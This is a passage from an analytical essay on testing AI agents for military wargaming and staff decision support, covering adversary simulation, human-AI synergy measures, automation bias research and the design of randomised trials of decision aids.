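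In November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, with trained agents that imitate adversaries and play against people or each other (DefenseScoop, 2025). At top speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* adds that agents should represent "every entity" and the software should handle tens of thousands of them. Modelling that many agents multiplies the guesswork about enemy behaviour that Compton and colleagues criticised.

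The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, its new wargaming system, in a two-week game with more than 150 participants in March 2026. According to the service's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), the system sped up analysis and kept people at the centre of planning and adjudication, so the game did not test AI opponents.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November that the Air Force "definitely" plans to use the same tools for Red as for Blue. He also warned that "adversaries may think differently than we do", according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, because an agent that learns Red's moves with Blue's tools, scoring and assumptions will tend to play like an American commander with Chinese equipment. Running more games would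 not correct that error. Niewood suggested building "personas" of commanders and operators, and said the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI. The evidence on China is thin because it has not fought a major regional war recently.

China's armed forces see their lack of recent combat as a reason to play more wargames, according to Black. By 2024 they had a simulation called AlphaWar, inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft program, and they held contests between people and machines to improve planning and develop decision aids. Another system, Mozi, covers everything from tactical actions to joint campaigns, keeps people in the loop, and can also train agents. Its designers modelled it on the commercial version of Command. American and Chinese officers may therefore be practising in similar games, and if the two simulations share a mistake, both sides could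 learn the same false lesson. Black gives no match results for either Chinese system, so it provides evidence of China's effort but not of how well the systems play.

### An AI that played Russia

Language models offer another way to represent an adversary, because they are trained on a great deal of text about it. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0, already a dated model, play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and a penalty for escalation, then give a single national decision.

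When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés split between those who wanted to continue and those who feared losing the public argument. The AI was therefore useful for testing the alliance's plans, whether or not Moscow would have responded the same way.

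The AI was less convincing as a portrayal of Russia. The attachés and four outside specialists recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable action and gradual pressure as Russian, but several found it too measured. It made no nuclear threats and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist, by contrast, compared Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

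Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the training text, which favours reasoned, consensus answers. The language models in Payne's nuclear crises were far less restrained. The two set-ups differed in many ways, but such a large contrast is reason to suspect that the instructions strongly influenced both results, as League and Dawson suggested for their own game. A planner can't learn from either result how Russia would behave.

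Wolfe recommends giving the AI a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that sharply raise its tolerance for risk. This would probably please the specialists, but adjusting an AI until they find it realistic makes it match their beliefs, which may be wrong. Western officers, for example, once found it realistic to cap the speed of Soviet attacks. The institute also had no human team play Russia in the same crisis, so we can't tell from its game whether the AI was better or worse than the usual role-players. Wolfe accepts that it is inherently difficult to check whether such behaviour is accurate.

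### Measuring the benefit

For training, the quantity to measure is how much more the trainees improve than a comparison group:

benefit = (trainees' score after − before) − (comparison group's score after − before)

The comparison group should spend the same number of hours in the same software, playing people or a scripted opponent. Otherwise the result will include gains from ordinary practice. The choice of final test matters as much as the choice of comparison group.

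| Final test | What a benefit could mean |
|---|---|
| Same scenario, same agent | Trainees learned the scenario or the agent's habits |
| New scenario, same agent | They learned something more general, but perhaps only about this agent |
| New scenario, human opponents | They play this wargame better |
| Different wargame, human opponents | Their judgement improved in a way that carries over |

The Marines could attempt the last of these tests with little extra work. Their other tournament, the Commandant's Cup, has four qualifying rounds between people, each in a different wargame. The first two ended on 30 November, the day before Mindgame began, and the others run from 7 January to 8 March 2027. Marine Corps University has each pair of opponents play twice and switch sides, so neither player benefits from a scenario that favors one side. Researchers could check whether people who also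 entered Mindgame improved more between the first two rounds and the last two than people who did not.

The comparison would be rough. Mindgame players are volunteers who might have improved anyway. The cup pairs winners with winners, so researchers would have to adjust for the strength of each opponent. Each person plays only four games before and four after. If the games are roughly independent, researchers would need about 200 players in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise in win rate. The cup admits at most 1,000 people, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit.

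When an agent is used to probe plans, the useful measure is how many weaknesses it finds that experts confirm and did not already know about. Suppose an agent beats a plan in 12 different ways, and experts judge that eight depend on errors in the simulation and three are familiar risks. That leaves one new finding, which may still justify the whole exercise. Giving a human red team the same plan and the same number of hours would show whether the agent was needed. Researchers can also estimate how much the agent misses by planting known flaws in a set of plans and counting how many it finds. Experts can be wrong about strange attacks, though. Many Go professionals would probably have dismissed the ring attack on KataGo, so researchers should test disputed weaknesses in a second simulation or a field exercise.

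An agent that represents a particular adversary should be tested on how well it forecasts that adversary's decisions before anyone knows them. Researchers can score its probabilities by perplexity, as for Maia, and compare them with forecasts by regional specialists. Past crises make a poor test for a language model because its training data probably includes how they ended. New decisions come slowly, but minor ones such as naval patrols, protests and exercises are frequent enough to start with. An agent that predicts these well could still be wrong about a war.

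## Whether people decide better with a stronger adviser

A staff can learn from an AI opponent by losing to it. When the AI is an adviser, the staff has to decide which of its suggestions to include in the plan. A stronger adviser makes more good suggestions, but they help only if the staff accepts them.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let P(H) be the performance of a person working alone, P(A) that of the AI working alone, and P(H+A) that of the person using the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, define two comparisons:

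augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Here max means the larger of the two numbers. *Synergy* is the harder test because the pair has to beat both the unaided person and the AI alone. Suppose a planner finds the best supply route in 60 per cent of exercises, the AI finds it in 85 per cent, and the planner with the AI finds it in 75 per cent. Augmentation is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points, and synergy is 75 − 85 = −10 percentage points.

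Researchers need to measure how well the planner does alone, P(H), how well the AI does alone, P(A), and how well the two do together. If the team scores 75 per cent and researchers have not measured P(H), they cannot rule out that the planner would have scored 80 per cent alone and that the AI distracted them. If the AI would have scored 85 per cent alone, researchers need P(A) to notice that the planner lowered the score. A win rate against champions is a kind of P(A), so it cannot show how well anyone would do with the AI's help.

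Negative synergy is a reason to let the AI decide if an organisation is free to do so, at least if the score covers everything that matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that law, ethics or safety often rule this out. Augmentation is then the better guide. Most commanders are not free to let the AI decide, but synergy is still worth measuring because a negative figure shows how much of the AI's ability their staff is wasting.

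Sometimes P(A), the AI's score when it works alone, has no meaning. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of human learning, as when grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas and then solved puzzles without it. A decision about how many casualties a town is worth also has no obvious AI-alone score.

### How good advice gets lost

An invented example shows how a better adviser can produce worse decisions. Let *h* be the probability that the person is right alone and *a* the probability that the adviser is right. The person accepts a share *r* of right advice and a share *w* of wrong advice, and otherwise ignores the advice and uses their own judgement. The pair is right with probability

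P(H+A) = a[r + (1 − r)h] + (1 − a)(1 − w)h

The first part covers cases where the adviser is right and the person either accepts the advice or reaches the right answer without it. The second covers cases where the adviser is wrong but the person ignores the advice and answers correctly.

In a hypothetical case, a person is right 70 per cent of the time and their adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. The person accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice, so the pair is right in 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.28 of cases, or about 87 per cent. If a new adviser is right 95 per cent of the time but is harder to follow, so that the person accepts only half of its right advice, the pair is right in about 82 per cent of cases.

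| Adviser alone | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 87% | +17 | −3 |
| 95% | 80% | 60% | 91% | +21 | −4 |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 82% | +12 | −13 |

The middle row shows that strength itself does no harm. If the stronger adviser were as easy to follow as the weaker one, the pair would improve to 91 per cent. The stronger adviser is the better choice as long as the person accepts at least 68 per cent of its correct advice.

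The calculation assumes that the person's own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the adviser is right or the person accepts the advice. In real cases, these are seldom independent. People may ignore right advice mostly when they have misunderstood the problem. If their own judgement is right only 40 per cent of the time in those cases, the figure for the first pair drops from 87 to 82 per cent.

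When the adviser is better than the person, the formula for synergy simplifies to

synergy = (1 − a)(1 − w)h − a(1 − r)(1 − h)

The first term counts the adviser's mistakes that the person corrects, and the second counts the adviser's right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. In the first row of the table, they are 2.8 and 5.4 points. As the adviser approaches perfection, the person has almost no mistakes left to correct but can still replace right answers with wrong ones.

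### Strong players as partners

Chess players often copy an engine's move and then cannot follow it up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether an engine could avoid this problem by taking a weak partner into account. In their tag-team game, each side has a strong "senior" engine and a weak "junior" that may not consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. In a second game, "hand and brain", the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior chooses the move.

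The junior was Maia, the engine that imitates human players, set to the level of roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site. The standard senior was Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero that plays far above human level. Hamade and colleagues built three alternative seniors. The "tree" agent added search to Maia, looking ahead as if everyone played like Maia. The "expector" calculated its average chance of winning over the next two moves, allowing for every combination of senior and junior. The "attuned" agent was a copy of Leela with extra training on games between mixed teams.

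The table gives each agent's win rate. In the first two columns, the opposing team had Leela as its senior and an identical Maia as its junior. In the last column, the tag-team version of each agent played Leela alone at ordinary chess.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
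| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The tree agent almost never scored against Leela at ordinary chess, but it was the better partner in both games. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because a team with Maia as its senior lost badly. On average, each of the expector's moves lowered its team's winning probability by 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's did. But each of its junior's moves lowered it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's junior, which more than offset the loss.

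Some of that advantage came from setting traps for the other team's junior, which does not help someone who wants advice. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trap-setting expector scored 62.5 per cent and the helping one 57 per cent, so helping a weak partner gave some advantage by itself, though less than the headline result suggests.

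The advantage also depended on how well the expector was matched to its partner. When the researchers paired an expector designed for a generic Maia with models of 23 individual players, its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, although it was still clearly ahead with 18 of them. It scored only 44 per cent when its junior partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, which makes quite different mistakes. Similarly, a military adviser trained on the habits of one headquarters' staff officers might suit them but serve the next headquarters worse than a standard adviser would. All the partners were programs, so the experiment shows that a stronger player isn't necessarily a more compatible partner, but not how much people would gain from compatibility.

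In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues tested AI agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and try to deliver as many bowls of soup as they can. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves across five kitchen layouts. They scored much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner who always acted as a copy would. Carroll and colleagues trained another agent alongside a model that imitated recorded human play. This agent scored higher on average with human partners than the self-play agents did.

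In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can safely prepare for a perfect opponent, because a weaker one can't do better against it. Preparing for a perfect partner in a cooperative task is riskier, because the plan can fail if the partner doesn't do its part. If an agent leaves a dish on the counter for a partner who never collects it, both lose time. An agent that holds a corridor open for a supporting unit similarly relies on that unit to use it.

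A similar problem arises in Hanabi, the cooperative card game at which Ataraxos's methods set records. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they have a limited number of hints to tell each other what they hold. The team shares one score, so each player has to work out what a partner meant by a hint. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play with two AI partners without telling them which was which. One partner followed rules written by its programmers, and the other had learned by a form of self-play meant to avoid private conventions that a new partner could not understand.

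The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner on nearly every question about trust, understanding and teamwork. The experiment had 29 players, so it could have missed a modest difference in scores. The preference still matters because officers can stop using an adviser they find baffling.

### Centaur chess

In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult an engine during the game. Later "freestyle" tournaments also allowed teams with several people and engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs, teams in which a human made the final decision with an engine's help, consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Engines were already better than the best human players by then.

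This is some of the best evidence of synergy in open competition, though it is not a controlled experiment. Entrants chose their own teams and tools, so a winning centaur may have had better software or preparation than the engines that entered alone. Kasparov thought a good process for using several engines could make up for weaker chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a study by Krakowski and colleagues (2023) that compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. It found that once players had strong engines, their ability at ordinary chess predicted less about their results, and their skill at choosing and configuring engines mattered more.

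Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to test what happens as the engine improves. Maia, now at the level of a strong amateur, and Leela each recommended a move. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 per cent and Leela alone 35 per cent. With a second copy of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48 to 50 per cent, and letting this manager search much more deeply added little. A manager that did not see the recommended moves, and learned only from game results which partner to trust in which positions, scored 54 per cent. Choosing by the partners' strengths was apparently more useful than judging each move, possibly because a very strong engine's evaluations assume better follow-up moves than the team will play.

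The researchers then gave Maia stronger and stronger versions of Leela as a partner. At the smallest gap in strength, both kinds of manager still beat Leela alone, though the learned one did so by a smaller margin. At the two larger gaps, neither did. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate both partners and the opponent, still beat Leela alone at every gap. Maia could therefore still contribute, but only in a small number of decisions that the practical managers could not identify. The oracle could identify them, but it had access to the opponent's reply to every move, and no staff has that information.

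Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that the human role changes as machines improve. People who overrule a much stronger engine on individual moves mostly add errors, but they may still be useful for setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Chess involves little of this work because its objective never changes. A military staff does much more of it, so the declining advantage of centaurs (human-engine teams) in chess is a poor guide to how much officers will eventually contribute. It is a better guide for narrow tasks with a fixed score, such as scheduling tanker flights.

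### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale.

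People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But person-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the better of two measured scores is often better partly by luck, especially when the person and the AI perform about equally well.

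The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a synergy of +0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

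A superhuman adviser is by definition better than the people it advises, at least on the task where it is superhuman. A person who uses it will probably improve but do worse than the adviser would alone. That may still be a large gain for a staff, since augmentation was also greatest, at 0.74, when the AI was better than the people.

Most of these experiments predate capable language models. Vaccaro and colleagues have since built a system in which AI agents search for, read and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to October 2026, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Augmentation was 0.53, and synergy was −0.35. These studies hardly overlap with those in the earlier analysis, so the agreement between the two sets of results is informative. Better models have evidently not eliminated the loss.

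The synergy figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments found larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. In both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict the effect in a particular headquarters. Few if any of the tasks resembled planning a campaign.

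### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject such advice despite evidence that it is good. In the reliance formula, automation bias raises *w* and algorithm aversion lowers *r*.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

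After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. However, these rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

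Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

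Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This result is doubtful because the totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. They therefore appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice.

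The finding about wrong advice is more convincing and is encouraging for armed forces, but it comes from a task that takes seconds and has a visible right answer. People can follow wrong advice much more often when they cannot easily check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Like a mammogram, a proposed course of action is harder to check than a tail fin, because its flaws may not show until the enemy finds them.

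A strong record can make decisions worse. The same review cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the cadet experiment, participants changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Relying more on a tested source is sensible if the description is true, but the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so reputation alone changed decisions. An agent that has beaten champions would have such a reputation in the headquarters.

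### Medical advice

Medical researchers have run large tests of what happens when ordinary people use a capable model. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios, then had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they normally would at home.

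When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The models chose the correct course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. On both measures, the users did no better than the control group.

Much of this loss happened before anyone accepted or rejected advice. Users often left out details that the model needed, which made its advice worse. They also failed to carry some of its correct suggestions into their final answers. In the reliance formula, the adviser's accuracy is fixed, but here it depended on what people typed. Military staffs would face the same difficulty with a game-trained agent, because it receives a complete and correctly formatted board during training, while in a headquarters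 somebody has to create that board from radio reports.

Physicians can judge a model's medical answers far better than the public can, but they may still gain little from using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and let a randomly chosen half of the physicians use a language model in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

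All the models in these trials are now well behind the best available. Newer models may ask better questions and so reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions. But people may still not use the answers, and the 2026 meta-analysis shows no sign that the gap between AI and its users has closed.

### Explanations and selective advice

An explanation can improve decisions by making advice more persuasive or by helping the person recognise mistakes. If it only makes advice more persuasive, people will accept more of it, whether it is right or wrong. If both acceptance rates in the first example rise to 90 per cent, the pair's accuracy rises only from 87 to 88 per cent, and even complete acceptance would only match the adviser's 90 per cent. Suppose instead that the explanation helps the person recognise mistakes, so acceptance of wrong advice falls from 60 to 20 per cent while acceptance of right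 advice stays at 80 per cent. The pair then does slightly better than the adviser. If acceptance of right advice also rises to 90 per cent, the pair's accuracy reaches 93 per cent.

The evidence on whether an AI's explanations help people decide is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, AI help improved people's performance more in experiments that included explanations, a result the researchers treat as exploratory. Language models may give better explanations, but other features of those experiments could also account for the result.

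The way an AI presents its advice may also affect decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a model's ordinary answer scored 5 percentage points higher than those without AI, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically clear. A staff that asks an AI for three courses of action instead of one may therefore not make a better choice.

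Another remedy is for the adviser to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. With the acceptance rates in the first example, advice improves the person's chance of being right only if the adviser is right at least 64 per cent of the time on that kind of case. Silence could also make people more willing to accept the advice they do receive. But this requires a way to tell when the adviser is unreliable, and KataGo was most confident in some of the games it was about to lose. An alternative, suggested by Shoresh and Loewenstein's learned manager, is to work out from past results who does better in which situations. That takes thousands of cases with known outcomes, so it is more practical for routine logistics than for invasions.

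### Training and changes to the workflow

Armed forces can also train the people who receive the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, which may explain why the cadets showed less automation bias than the public. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. The comparison adjusts for practice scores but can't separate the effect of training from differences in who becomes a cadet. Randomly assigning cadets to take the AI course before or after the experiment would be a much better test of training.

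Horowitz and Kahn found a further hint in the original survey that general knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to take. Among people who had done badly during practice, only about half of the changes made after AI advice were corrections for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. However, people who know a lot about AI differ in other ways as well.

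Changing the order of work may improve decisions more than changing the adviser. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI each made an independent diagnosis. The AI then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from the score in either workflow.

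These gains are much larger than the 2 points in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the method would be easy to copy in a headquarters. A planning cell could write down its own choice before opening the agent's, then discuss only the differences. However, the reported comparison is with traditional resources, so some of the gain may have come from a better model rather than the workflow. There is also no sign of synergy, since the clinicians got closer to the AI's level without passing it.

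### Delegating part of the task

In almost all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI and the person both worked on the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. An organisation can instead give each the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative or positive. In the 2026 update, which has more evidence, divided labour is associated with greater augmentation and greater synergy. However, researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that were easy to divide, so the effect of dividing it needs to be tested in a direct experiment.

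For the brigade that has to capture a town, the agent might calculate march times, fuel and the order in which units cross a bridge, while officers decide how much risk to accept and what to do if the enemy negotiates. Officers would check whether the inputs were right and whether the plan still served its purpose. They wouldn't check each fuel figure by eye, since that would mostly introduce mistakes.

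Letting the AI make the whole decision would remove the loss from poor reliance and, in the worked example, raise accuracy from 82 to 95 per cent. That figure applies only if the AI is right 95 per cent of the time on the decisions the brigade actually faces, which can't be established from an agent's record in Atlatl or Command. Delegation is easiest to justify for tasks such as allocating trucks, where the staff can measure the AI's accuracy directly and easily reverse a mistake. It is hardest to justify for a decision to attack, which the staff can't repeat to estimate an error rate and can't undo.

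## How to test a decision aid directly

Nobody can repeat a real attack, so a direct test of a decision aid has to compare staffs that plan the same fictional attack with and without the aid.

### What an aid is worth

The quantity to estimate is

value of the aid = E[u(decisions with the aid)] − E[u(decisions without it)] − costs

where *u* scores a decision by the results the commander cares about, and E is the average over the situations in which the staff would use the aid. Costs include computing, training, and the hours officers spend entering data and checking output, all converted to the same scale. Before subtracting costs, this is augmentation measured in the value of decisions. It can be negative, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift", a common word for the effect of giving people AI. The word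 implies an improvement before anyone has measured one.

People who receive advice may also gather more or less information themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) therefore models three quantities separately: the quality of the decision, the burden of gathering information, and the net value after subtracting that burden. For example, a brigade that trusts an AI forecast might send out fewer patrols. Its plans could get slightly worse while the net value rises, because fewer soldiers risk their lives scouting. A trial that measured only the quality of the plans would miss that benefit.

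An aid's value also depends on what the staff already knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write v(*S*) for the most that a decision-maker could gain from information *S* by using it perfectly. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is what the AI tells them, then

benefit of the AI = [v(A, H) − v(H)] − behavioural penalty

The bracketed term is what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, and the penalty is what the person loses by using its advice badly. Testing the AI alone estimates v(*A*), which is not in the formula. Amin and colleagues prove that the bracketed term can be any multiple of v(*A*), from zero upwards.

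In an invented case, a brigade gains 40 points by attacking a weak position, loses 60 by attacking a strong one, and scores 0 if it waits. Attacking is therefore better than waiting only if the position is more than 60 per cent likely to be weak. The staff initially puts that probability at 10 per cent. A patrol then sends a report that is six times as likely if the position is weak as if it is strong, which raises the probability to 40 per cent. An AI forecast of the same strength would also raise it from 10 to 40 per cent, so neither is enough on its own to justify an attack. If they rest on separate evidence, together they raise the probability to 80 per cent, and an attack gains 20 points on average. In this case, the forecast is useful only to a staff that also has the report.

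Now suppose the AI based its forecast on the same patrol report. The probability is still 40 per cent, but a staff that counts the report twice will believe it is 80 per cent, attack, and lose 20 points on average. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Because of it, participants in a trial should have the information a real staff would have, including any that the AI also uses. In their model, when the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, a weak AI makes decisions worse, a better one improves them, and a strong enough one does best alone. A result for one version of an aid may therefore not hold for the next.

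### Comparison groups

The comparison group determines what a trial can show. *Viability* is the percentage of proposed courses of action that judges rate as executable and tactically valid. Suppose teams with the AI achieve a viability of 68 per cent. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Comparison group | Viability | Claim that the comparison supports |
|---|---:|---|
| People alone | 48% | The aid adds 20 points |
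| People with an extra hour | 57% | The aid adds 11 points more than an hour's work does |
| People with a checklist and route calculator | 60% | The AI adds 8 points to what a cheap aid achieves |
| People with a weaker agent in the same software | 66% | Stronger play adds 2 points |
| AI alone | 74% | The people lower the AI's score by 6 points |

Evaluators who ran only the first comparison would credit the AI with all 20 points. Some of those points may come from the software around it, since any tool that makes officers list the enemy's options and check their own fuel could improve a plan. The checklist group shows how much of the gain comes from those steps. The extra-hour group is needed if officers take about an hour to set up the scenario for the agent, because they could have spent that hour planning.

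Comparing users of a superhuman agent with users of a weaker one is the most direct test of whether superhuman play matters. Both groups use the same screens and differ only in whether their agent beats champions or loses to good amateurs. If the two groups' plans are equally good, the stronger agent's extra skill did not help, though the aid as a whole may be useful.

The AI-alone group needs no participants, so there is little reason to leave it out. But somebody still has to enter each scenario. If the developer's engineers carefully clean the data for this group while busy officers enter it for the others, some of the AI's apparent superiority will come from the engineers' work.

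### Assigning teams and choosing scenarios

Researchers should decide at random which teams get the aid. If teams choose for themselves, the most enthusiastic or capable may choose the AI, and their ability will make it look more useful than it is. Researchers should usually assign whole teams rather than individuals, because officers who plan together share ideas.

People randomly assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, which makes the aid look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns that they may use commercial tools after hours, especially if they can earn a bonus. Planning trials that last several days have the same problem, so researchers should supply the computers and log their use. They should still offer incentives, because the same standard notes that good ones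 may change performance dramatically, and officers with nothing at stake may accept the first plan on the screen.

If every team works both with and without the aid, differences in skill between teams don't affect the comparison. Half the teams should start with the aid and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Each team also needs new scenarios for its second turn, and the researchers should swap which set goes with the aid. Order can still matter, because a team that learns a good idea from the aid on Monday can use it without the aid on Tuesday, which raises the unaided score and hides part of the benefit. If teams are likely to learn from the aid, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero did, it is safer to compare separate groups with and without it.

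The scenarios must be new to the agent and its developers as well as to the participants. A fair set includes ordinary problems, roughly as often as a headquarters meets them, and some that the agent's training did not cover, such as an enemy that retreats unexpectedly or a map with out-of-date information about a bridge. Researchers should report results on the unusual cases separately, because too many of them would distort the average.

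The participants should resemble the eventual users in skill, training and working conditions. The developer's own staff are poor substitutes because they know which outputs to ignore. Very good planners may have less to gain than average ones, but they may also be better at spotting bad advice, so a trial with only one kind of user can overestimate or underestimate how much the aid helps others.

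Finally, the graders should not know who wrote a plan. An officer who dislikes AI may mark AI-aided plans down, while one who expects AI to be brilliant may forgive a strange route. AI-aided plans may also be longer or tidier, so someone outside the grading panel should put all the plans into the same format. After marking each plan, the graders can guess whether its writers had the aid. If half the plans were aided and the graders guess right much more than half the time, they could tell the plans apart and their scores may be biased.

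### What to measure

Viability is a sensible first measure because a plan that can't be carried out, such as one that sends tanks over a footbridge, is useless whatever its other merits. But one viable plan can lose three times as many soldiers as another, so an aid could improve plans a great deal without making more of them viable.

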